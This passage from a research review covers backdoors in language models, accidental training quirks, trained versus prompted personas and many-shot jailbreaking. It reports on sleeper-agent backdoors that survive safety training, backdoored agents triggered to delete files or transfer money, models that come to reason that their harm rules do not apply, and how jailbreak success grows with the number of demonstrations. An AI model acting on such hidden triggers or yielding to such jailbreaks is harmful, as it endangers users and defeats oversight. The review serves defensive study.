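Definitions were almost as weak against classification backdoors. With definitions added, three attacks on Llama 2 in an emotion task still succeeded at least 94% of the time, compared with 99 to 100% without them. The attacks differed from those of Mo and colleagues, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that the kind of added text matters as well as the kind of task. Labeled examples, unlike definitions, show a model how to do the task.

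### Training when nobody knows the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of training against backdoors, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately put backdoors into models and then applied safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the behaviors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that elicit bad behavior and train against them. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

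The training objective helps explain this. When the data never contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on every example, and the objective never penalizes the triggered response. If adversarial training finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can satisfy the objective by learning to respond only to the real one.

#### Acting on activations, or finding the trigger

Researchers have since had more success with methods designed for this problem. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) replaces the search over inputs with a search over the model's internal activations. Training perturbs the activations to favor a harmful response and teaches the model to prefer a harmless one anyway. An unknown trigger also has to act through the activations, so the perturbations can imitate its effect. The developer needs only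 a rough idea of the unwanted response. The method worked very well on all five backdoored models tested, without clearly harming their ordinary performance.

Another approach is to find the trigger and train against it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Further training with the recovered trigger and 512 ordinary prompts cut mean attack success from 95% to 1%, while the average quality score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. In one test, an attacker tried to hide a backdoor by penalizing the change that the trigger caused in the model's first predictions. The penalty also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%.

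A developer who controls the original training can intervene earlier, during that training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a system prompt mentioning a trigger during training on poisoned data kept the backdoor from working under neutral prompts. System prompts that mentioned no trigger were ineffective.

#### Unlearning one backdoor to remove another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each with a three-word trigger. The triggered behaviors were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in capitals or lowercase, and producing one of two fixed sentences. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text that sometimes contained the trigger but continued normally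 after it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French backdoor. Training on the same kind of text with no triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer. This control also fits the *Sleeper Agents* result, although the removal training lasted only 20 steps. The fixed-sentence backdoors, by contrast, mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, with attack success averaging close to 100%. Bouger and colleagues find that transfer is stronger when two removals change the model's activations in similar ways.

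If removal transfers between backdoors, a defender can install one with a known trigger and then unlearn it, hoping to remove an unknown one too. Huang and colleagues tested this in more than 100 experiments on Qwen3-8B, which acted as an agent using software tools. The original triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and the triggered actions included deleting files and transferring money.

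Installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, before any unlearning. In other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead (19 runs). When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original action never survived intact. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original. When the unlearning taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task, attack success for the original fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

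An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by installing several together. When a model had two to four, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them. Defenders who knew one of the original triggers did better: unlearning that backdoor reduced the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

A model can stop taking the harmful action and still recognize the trigger. In one version of the training, Huang and colleagues taught the model to acknowledge the defensive trigger and decline the harmful action. It still recognized that trigger every time but almost never acted on it. Traces of the original trigger also remained in one model's intermediate layers after its behavior had returned to normal. In the 19 rerouted cases, a trigger that had lost its old action acquired a new one. A model that still recognizes a trigger may therefore be easier to corrupt again, although Huang and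 colleagues did not test this.

### Quirks that nobody intended

Training can also link a behavior to a cue by accident. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace such quirks to the way developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets. Each dataset teaches an intended behavior, but its prompts may share a format or vocabulary that the model learns as a cue. (A later section covers other triggers that arise from mixed training data.)

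Their clearest case is Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to challenge users' mistaken premises. About 250 of those prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers reject the claim. The trained model also rejected true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

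Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on altered data. Removing some of the false-invention examples, or adding true ones with correct answers, reduced the wrongful rejections. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims, so they kept the intended behavior. Tülu 3's later training, which used preference optimization and reinforcement learning, strengthened some quirks and weakened others but generally did not eliminate them. Larger versions of the model had them too.

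Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a similar quirk with arithmetic. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It was hard to identify what triggered the error. In 20 tries of each prompt, Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?".

#### More text, fewer quirks

Murray and colleagues then tested whether earlier exchanges in the prompt changed how often Tülu 3 rejected true inventions. They used examples of accepting true claims, examples from the training data that caused the quirk, and random exchanges from similar and unrelated datasets.

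Every kind of context lowered the rejection rate well below its no-context level. Content still mattered, since accepting examples lowered the rate more than rejecting ones, but ten rejecting examples still left it far below where it started. Under the simple Bayesian sum, examples of rejection should have raised the rate or, at worst, left it unchanged.

The rejecting examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each one the claim was false and the rejection was right. A careful reader would learn from them to reject only false claims. This could explain why they failed to raise the rate, but not why random exchanges lowered it. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model learned the quirk on short, isolated questions, so any preceding exchange makes the prompt less like the ones on which it learned to reject claims.

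Extra text does not always have this effect. When Chen and colleagues added random tokens or an unrelated sentence to the backdoored Llama 2's inputs, attack success stayed between 97 and 100%. They added a few dozen words at most, whereas Murray and colleagues added whole exchanges before the question, so it no longer opened the conversation. The triggers also differed, since a trigger word remains present when text is added around it, but if the cue is partly that a question stands alone, any earlier exchange removes that part.

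### Separating content from the presence of text

An experiment whose only control is no prompt therefore measures the effect of the prompt's content together with the effect of adding any text. Separating them requires a third condition, with neutral text of similar length, format and position. The invented figures below show how adding this condition can change the conclusion.

| Text before the question | True claims rejected | Change from no text (nats) | Change from neutral text (nats) |
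|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | +1.5 |
| Neutral exchanges | 25% | −1.5 | – |
| Examples of rejecting | 35% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Examples of accepting | 10% | −2.6 | −1.1 |

The rejecting examples seem to discourage rejection when compared with no text, but they encourage it when compared with neutral exchanges, as their content would suggest. More than half of the apparent benefit of the accepting examples also comes from the presence of earlier exchanges, regardless of their content.

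The same problem affects transition points. In Bigelow and colleagues' curve, the prior is the log-odds with no demonstrations. If the first exchange lowers the log-odds by 1.5 nats whatever it contains, and each demonstration adds 0.5 nats, the model will need three more demonstrations than its prior implies to reach even odds. Measuring the starting point after neutral exchanges would avoid this error.

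Neutral text used as a control has to resemble the text being tested. Random tokens are a suitable control for BackdoorAlign's planted safety prefix. They are a poor control for demonstrations because random tokens don't reproduce the form of a conversation. Neutral text can also make a model less safe, as the Alpaca template did for Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama.

When Murray and colleagues repeated their search for quirks in Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place, they found far fewer failures, and those they found were harder to reproduce. The prompts describe in detail how the model should behave, but they also put a great deal of text before the user's question. Here too, a neutral system prompt of the same length is needed to show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

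## Trained personas against persona prompts

A persona affects almost everything a model writes, unlike a backdoor or a quirk, which appears in response to a particular cue. Developers can describe a persona in a system prompt or train it into the weights. On the Bayesian view, a trained persona is part of the prior, so later text should change it less easily than it would change a prompted one.

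Prompted personas wear off. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested characters such as HAL 9000 in seven models, and every metric got worse over long dialogues, especially goal-oriented ones. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier findings that, as conversations grow, models forget such instructions and return to their default patterns. But trained personas can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), three models without a system prompt moved away from their usual assistant persona in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness, but only slightly in conversations about coding or writing.

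### Building a character in three stages

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open method for training a model's character. The paper applies the method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 11 personas that include sarcastic, poetic, over-apologetic, loving and deliberately misaligned assistants.

1. **Constitution.** The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. The humorous assistant's list, for example, includes a statement about finding ways to bring levity to serious subjects.
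2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. **Introspection.** With the constitution in its prompt, the distilled model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as biographies and diary entries, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts, without the constitution, completes the training.

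Both training stages are forms of context distillation, so they turn a prompted disposition into a trained one.

To measure how much the character had changed, Maiya and colleagues asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and had another model judge which trait it showed. They repeated this with about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. After training on the loving constitution, the three models, which came from different companies, had much the same character, and the average correlation between their rankings had risen from 0.44 to 0.87.

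### Telling a model to drop the role

The main comparison covered four ways of producing a persona: a system prompt, activation steering, distillation alone and the full training method. Maiya and colleagues collected answers to 500 ordinary prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. They then repeated the prompts with one of eight added instructions, such as to stop role-playing or answer neutrally. A persona had withstood the instruction if the classifier could still identify it.

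Prompted personas often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Steered personas did much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the easiest to recognize on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

The wording of some instructions favors the trained persona. One tells the model to respond in the way that feels most like itself. A model trained to be sarcastic can obey this instruction and stay sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its default. A model that is sarcastic only because of its system prompt can reasonably take the same instruction as a request to stop. The result shows that training changed the default, but not that the trained persona can withstand an instruction that opposes it.

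The instructions to answer neutrally, or in the style of a helpful and harmless assistant, are a harder test because they explicitly ask the model to drop the persona. But a high score on them has a drawback, since a user who asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious probably wants it to comply. Maiya and colleagues averaged the results over all eight instructions, so the average does not separate a changed default from a failure to follow instructions.

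The classifier also mostly measures style. It has to choose one of the 11 personas, and "generic assistant" isn't an option. If a misaligned model kept its manner but gave better advice, or lost its manner but still gave harmful advice, the classifier could miss the difference. Some personas, such as the loving one, are also close to how assistants already behave. *ANIMASK* (2026) found this overlap in simulated stories, where the model's default action suited the assigned character at about 75% of decision points. A persona can therefore seem to persist when the model has returned to its default.

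Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. In a test of coherence, for example, GLM 4.5 Air chose the trained Llama's answers over the prompted Llama's 89% of the time. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers for the distillation stage, so it may have favored text that resembled its own.

All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, but *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) later tried similar training on the larger Gemma-4-31B. The best of the trained versions made the intended cautious choice more often than its prompted teacher on the main tests. Results varied by model family, and no constitution raised Qwen3.5-9B far above its starting point on the medium-stakes test.

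### Starting from the original model's answer

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether a persona survives contrary evidence in the conversation. The original model, with no persona, answered a user's message. The user then asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the next reply with that generic answer in its context.

The table shows how well the classifier identified the persona in that second reply. The F1 score combines the share of a persona's answers that the classifier labels correctly with the share of its labels for that persona that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

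| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This test is fairer than telling the model to be itself, because the earlier answer doesn't redefine what the user wants. But a single answer is weak evidence against a trained persona. Adding more answers would show how many it takes for the model to drop the persona, and therefore how much the introspection stage strengthened it.

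The improvement may also come simply from more training on the persona rather than from introspection. The distillation data averaged about 6 million tokens, and the introspection stage added about 8 million more. Another 8 million tokens of distillation might have helped as much. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective data to find out why it helps.

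### The same role in the weights and in the prompt

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one description of a "safe role", a fictional person who is honest, kind and highly moral, to compare training and prompting in LRC-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For the trained version, another model answered personality questionnaires and questions about everyday situations in that role, and refused some harmful requests. They then fine-tuned LRC-4B on these answers without including the description. For the prompted version, they put the description in LRC-4B's system prompt.

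The first test measured attack success on harmful requests, some of them disguised. The second test made the model's answer begin with a phrase agreeing to the request. The tests used different sets of requests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Version of LRC-4B | Standard tests | Answer begins with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Safe role in the system prompt | 33.0% | 16.7% |
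| Trained on refusals and ordinary conversations | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| Trained on the safe role, including refusals | 18.8% | 5.0% |

The trained role was much safer than the prompted one, but much of the difference probably came from the refusals in its training data. A model trained on refusals of the same requests, without the role, also did better than the prompted model. Adding the role to that training lowered attack success by another 3.4 points on the standard tests and 7.7 points when the answer began with agreement. A fairer test of prompting would include the refusals in the prompt along with the role description.

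The role was harder to train into models that already had a strong assistant persona. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, attacks after a forced agreement succeeded 28.6% of the time with the role-based training and 17.2% with the ordinary refusal training. Pang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already given the model a behavioral profile, which the new training had to change.

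### Making persona prompts matter less

A developer may want a model to be equally accurate whatever persona its prompt assigns, but persona prompts still have large side effects. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), persona prompts gave expert answers more depth but lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in every model evaluated.

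Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied how training affects this sensitivity. They focused on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. They tested each model under 16 personas, including experts and a kindergartener, and calculated a persona stability score by dividing its lowest accuracy by its highest. The score is 1 when the persona makes no difference to accuracy.

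Among publicly released models, the Qwen3 family, whose models were trained with RLVR or learned from models that were, was more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3. These families differ in many other ways, so Oh and colleagues also trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same grade-school math problems. Their method, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to each training question, and none of the training personas appeared in the tests.

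The table shows results on MATH500, a harder set of math problems, and on a test of how consistently a model plays an assigned role. The gap is the difference in log-odds between the highest and lowest accuracy, calculated from the reported averages.

| Training | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Stability score | Gap (nats) | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.75 | 3.19 |
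| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, with personas | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 | 0.10 | 2.88 |
| Supervised, with personas and answers in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 | 0.75 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 0.65 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 0.31 | 3.41 |

RLVR made the model slightly less sensitive to personas and slightly worse at role-play. Supervised fine-tuning reduced sensitivity more, but lowered the highest accuracy and damaged role-play the most. The controlled experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that RLVR is uniquely good at producing stability. On easy coding problems, RLVR lowered the stability score from 0.741 to 0.721.

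The supervised runs with personas show the same pattern that Lyu and colleagues found with safety prompts. Training on persona prompts paired with ordinary answers taught the model to ignore the prompts, while training on answers in character left the prompts' full effect on accuracy in place. PerMix-RLVR avoids this trade-off because it rewards only the final answer, so the model can write in character as long as it solves the problem.

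Oh and colleagues explain the effect of RLVR as a filter on styles. Suppose a style leads to a correct answer with probability μ. The ideal training result multiplies the style's original probability by a factor proportional to

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ,

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Styles that often lead to correct answers become more common. If training includes a persona, their formula also implies that the log-odds of a correct answer under that persona rise by exactly 1/β.

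This reveals a weakness in the stability score, which can rise even when the choice of persona matters just as much. Suppose accuracy is 30% under one persona and 50% under another, and 1/β is 2. Training would raise them to 76% and 88%, and the stability score would rise from 0.60 to 0.86. Yet the choice of persona would still shift the log-odds by 0.85 nats. The score would improve only because both accuracies had moved closer to 100%. In the experiment, PerMix-RLVR also reduced the gap in nats, so personas did matter less, which this idealized theory doesn't predict.

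Stability can also conflict with playing a role faithfully, since a convincing kindergartener shouldn't be able to solve competition problems. A judge compared answers written under a kindergartener persona and found Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of pairs, and less childlike in 33.0%. Other fine-tuning can accidentally disrupt prompted personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently a model answers the same question under the same persona. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered this measure by 75% on average, and fine-tuning on secure code lowered it by 60%.

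### Resisting only harmful personas

Ideally, a model would reject harmful personas and still adopt useful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) came close to training such a model at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training.

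The researchers then added persona prompts to five health and mental-health tests. A prompt for a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A persona that encouraged forbidden mental-health responses lowered the comparison model's score by 0.211 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.032. A careful medical persona raised their scores about equally, by 0.088 and 0.093. The training had therefore weakened the effect of the harmful prompts without making the model ignore persona prompts in general.

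The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of answers on alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. On most of those tests it still scored higher when neither model refused, so refusals don't explain all of its general improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues relate their results to the theory that post-training selects a persona, and suggest that training may entrench some personas more deeply than others. Li and colleagues pursue the stricter goal of making a persona unavailable even on request.

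#### A control with random rewards

A model might resist harmful personas because it was exposed to them in training, whatever the training rewarded. Singh (2026) tested this in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* The models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. In addition to the game's payoffs, some runs rewarded moral actions, and others rewarded moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored.

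Singh then gave the models choices in short stories, such as whether a shopkeeper should help a poor family with a sick child or serve a wealthy customer first. Each option had ratings for harm, deception and similar qualities, which combined into a score from 0 to 1, where lower was more ethical. Five persona prompts pushed the models towards unethical choices through means such as an appeal to expert authority or a ruthless fictional character.

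The main experiment used Gemma-2-27B, 205 stories and five random seeds. In the morally trained runs and one of the random-reward runs, a quarter of the training episodes included persona prompts.

| Reward in training | Score without a persona | Average increase under five personas | Score as a named character | Score as a generic character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 | 0.298 |
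| Random, with personas | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 | 0.297 |
| Random, without personas | 0.058 | 0.177 | 0.285 | 0.307 |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.047 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 | 0.048 |

Including the personas in training made almost no difference when the rewards were random, so the resistance depended on what the training rewarded. The random rewards had the same range and frequency as those for moral reasoning, which makes them a good control for that condition. To show that the moral content mattered, Singh would also have needed a run that rewarded good reasoning about some other subject.

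The result for moral actions is harder to explain. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so only 10 of 3,040 training samples earned a positive reward for a moral action. Singh suggests that even these rare rewards can guide training in a consistent direction. The random rewards were far more frequent, so comparing against them can't rule out that some other property of rare rewards was responsible.

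Named characters remained a weakness, possibly because training had included the generic character but not the named ones. But a gap also appeared in earlier runs without any personas in training, where the morally trained models scored 0.05 to 0.06 as a generic character and about 0.13 as the named one. Singh suggests that a named character gives the model a stronger identity to adopt. In Bayesian terms, a famous name may be strong evidence because pretraining text describes the character in detail.

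Moral training also lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on a separate test of ethical judgment from 78% to about 67%. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting with the named character completely overrode the training, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B were too uncertain to show an effect. A safety instruction placed before the persona could not replace training. It reduced the fictional character's effect by only 1 to 14% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and increased it in most conditions in the smaller models.

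### When later training opposes the character

A character that withstands prompts may still weaken under further training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that included rules to be honest and avoid harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the model without character training gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

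The character had slowed the change, but not because of its rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule changed about as slowly. The character also affected how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues then tried to restore the character by putting the constitution in the prompt or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

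## Training against behavior elicited by many demonstrations

Researchers have measured the effect of training against a prompted disposition most closely for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt shows an assistant answering dozens or hundreds of harmful requests and then adds a new one. Such prompts became practical in 2023, when the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more.

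### How the behavior grows

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave harmful answers after different numbers of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
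| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A test with eight demonstrations would have almost entirely missed the harmful behavior. Harmful answers became as likely as not before 128 demonstrations for deception and discrimination, but were still less likely than that at 205 for violence and hate. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the trait.

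Success rates near zero hide differences between models, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-probability of particular harmful answers. This number is about 2.3 nats for an answer with a probability of 10% and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

negative log-probability after n demonstrations = C · n^(−α) + K.

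- C sets the height of the curve.
- α sets how quickly the curve falls.
- K is the floor that the curve approaches after very many demonstrations. It is above zero for long answers, because even a fully willing model could word them in many ways.

Six sets of ordinary questions, on subjects such as logic, common sense and trivia, produced curves of the same form. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through general in-context learning. If so, training that blocks the jailbreaking could also damage a model's ability to learn from useful examples. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper curves on many tasks and needed fewer demonstrations.

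### Intercept and slope

If K is zero, taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

ln(negative log-probability) = ln C − α · ln n.

The intercept, ln C, is the height of the line at one demonstration, since a logarithmic axis has no zero. Anil and colleagues use it to represent how unlikely the behavior is before the demonstrations take effect. The slope, −α, measures how fast the model learns the behavior from the demonstrations.

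The invented figures below show why the difference matters. They give the probability of a harmful answer when K is zero.

| Effect of training | 1 demonstration | 16 | 256 | Needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C = 10, α = 0.5) | 0.005% | 8% | 54% | 208 |
| C doubled | 0.0000002% | 0.7% | 29% | 833 |
| α halved | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | About 43,000 |
| α cut to zero | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | Never |

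In a test with one demonstration, doubling C looks much more effective than halving α, which doesn't change the result. But a prompt four times as long cancels the effect of doubling C, while halving α protects the model over a much greater range of prompt lengths.

A parallel shift on this plot differs from a lower prior on the log-odds plot used for the Bayesian reading. A lower prior reduces the behavior's log-probability by the same number of nats at every prompt length before the behavior becomes common. Doubling C makes the harmful answer 10 nats less likely after one demonstration but only 1.25 nats less likely after 64. So if training moves only the intercept, its benefit shrinks as the prompt grows.

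### What training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked how the curves changed during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for a helpful, harmless assistant. Both raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely without demonstrations, but neither flattened the slope or significantly changed K.

They then trained specifically against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless responses to prompts containing up to 10 harmful demonstrations, and tested the trained model with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through that stage, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. A preference model penalized harmful answers. Using the attack in as many as half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference.

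Again, the intercept rose and the slope stayed about the same. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that fine-tuning "merely delayed" the harmful answers. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Llama's Base and Instruct versions. The Instruct version had a lower prior, but enough demonstrations could still overcome it.

A delay might be sufficient if the context window were short enough. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the demonstrations with another kind of jailbreak reduced the number needed, which could cancel the benefit of a higher intercept. They also found that targeted training on 10 demonstrations did not flatten the curve for prompts with up to 30, but their tests don't establish what training on longer prompts would do.

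### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A deployer who controls the incoming prompt can add text to it instead of retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tested this on prompts with 205 demonstrations of deception. Placing warnings before and after the prompt cut attack success from 61% to 2%, a reduction of 4.3 nats in the log-odds. Placing demonstrations of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%, a reduction of 0.3 nats. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary long prompts.

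The warnings may have worked better than the examples of refusing because of their position, since the warnings also appeared at the end of the prompt, while the refusals appeared only at the start. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that position alone can make a large difference with Llama-3.1-8B. Their defense adds one fixed example of a refusal. Attack success was 63.5% without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it among the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it after the final request. (The paper gives 63.5% as the rate for 32 harmful demonstrations in one place and 64 in another.) With the refusal at the end, the rate never exceeded 4.2%, even after 256 harmful demonstrations.

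The refusal had little effect on harmless requests. Llama refused 9.2% of them on one test, up from 9.0%. Two methods of training models against harmful multi-turn conversations did worse on both measures. They lowered many-shot success to 25.0% and 28.0%, and the better one raised the refusal rate on the same harmless requests to 28.0%.

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful demonstration moves the model's activations for the final request a little further from the region associated with refusing. They say the added refusal moves the activations back, but this can't be right as described. Llama processes text from left to right, so text after a request cannot alter the activations at the request itself, and the refusal must act on the tokens that follow. A simpler explanation is that the model gives the latest example the most weight, as the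 small models did in Liu's labeling experiments.

### Training that flattened the curve

Fine-tuning had a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which combined it with input sanitization. The deployer removes any special tokens that mark user and assistant turns from the user's text. The demonstrations no longer look like real earlier turns, and an attacker can only imitate the markers with invented labels.

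They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some contained many harmful demonstrations, with either real markers or invented labels, followed by an appropriate final answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

The table gives the slope on four test sets. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the harmful answers' negative log-probability each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as demonstrations are added.

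| Test set | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

Sanitization alone flattened the slope for harmful requests but left the slope for insults at −0.013, the same as in the original model. Fine-tuning flattened all four slopes, and on three sets the curve no longer fell. Sets 2 and 3 came from sources not used in training.

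The models' answers improved too. After 48 demonstrations of insults, two judge models rated only 3–4% of the original model's answers as appropriate. Sanitization alone raised that share to 27–46%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 97–100%. On the three sets of harmful requests, sanitization alone made nearly every answer appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked this well partly because such a small model struggles to interpret invented labels, in which case it would help larger models less.

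#### The cost to ordinary learning

Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the trained model could still learn from examples by giving it strings of ones and zeros paired with the words "odd" and "even", without stating the rule. It did as well as the original model. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general conversation test, compared with 7.85 before training, a difference well within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

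The damage appeared in long, harmless conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges preferred the original model's answers 52 to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23% of the time. The fine-tuned model used fewer lists and explanations, though none of its answers was truly inappropriate.

These results rule out a general loss of in-context learning, but the test with ones and zeros is fairly close to the number sequences in the training data. A harder test would measure whether the model can pick up a behavior closer to the blocked one, such as a blunt but harmless tone, from demonstrations in earlier turns.

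#### Does training move only the intercept?

The claim that training moves only the intercept is wrong as a general rule about fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery's results are a counterexample, at least for one 8-billion-parameter model and prompts of up to 48 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues limited the claim to the methods they had tried, and left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of training might do better.

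Part of the flattening could come from training adding a fixed amount to the negative log-probability at every prompt length. This would make the line look flatter on logarithmic axes even if each demonstration had the same effect as before. But a fixed addition can't make a falling curve level or rising, as happened on three of the four sets. On those sets, the demonstrations must have lost their effect or begun to favor an appropriate answer. The model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful exchanges as a cue to refuse.

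Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to their examples with invented labels. Without those examples, their model did not generalize beyond its training data. Prompt length could also explain the difference. They trained on prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations and tested on up to 48, so the tests hardly went beyond the lengths seen in training, while Anil and colleagues tested on prompts three times as long as their longest training prompt. Training on short prompts with invented labels and testing on long ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

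These results don't refute the stronger claim that no such training protects a model at every length. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery project that harmful answers to these requests would begin to appear at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context they used.

### What the model learns from the demonstrations

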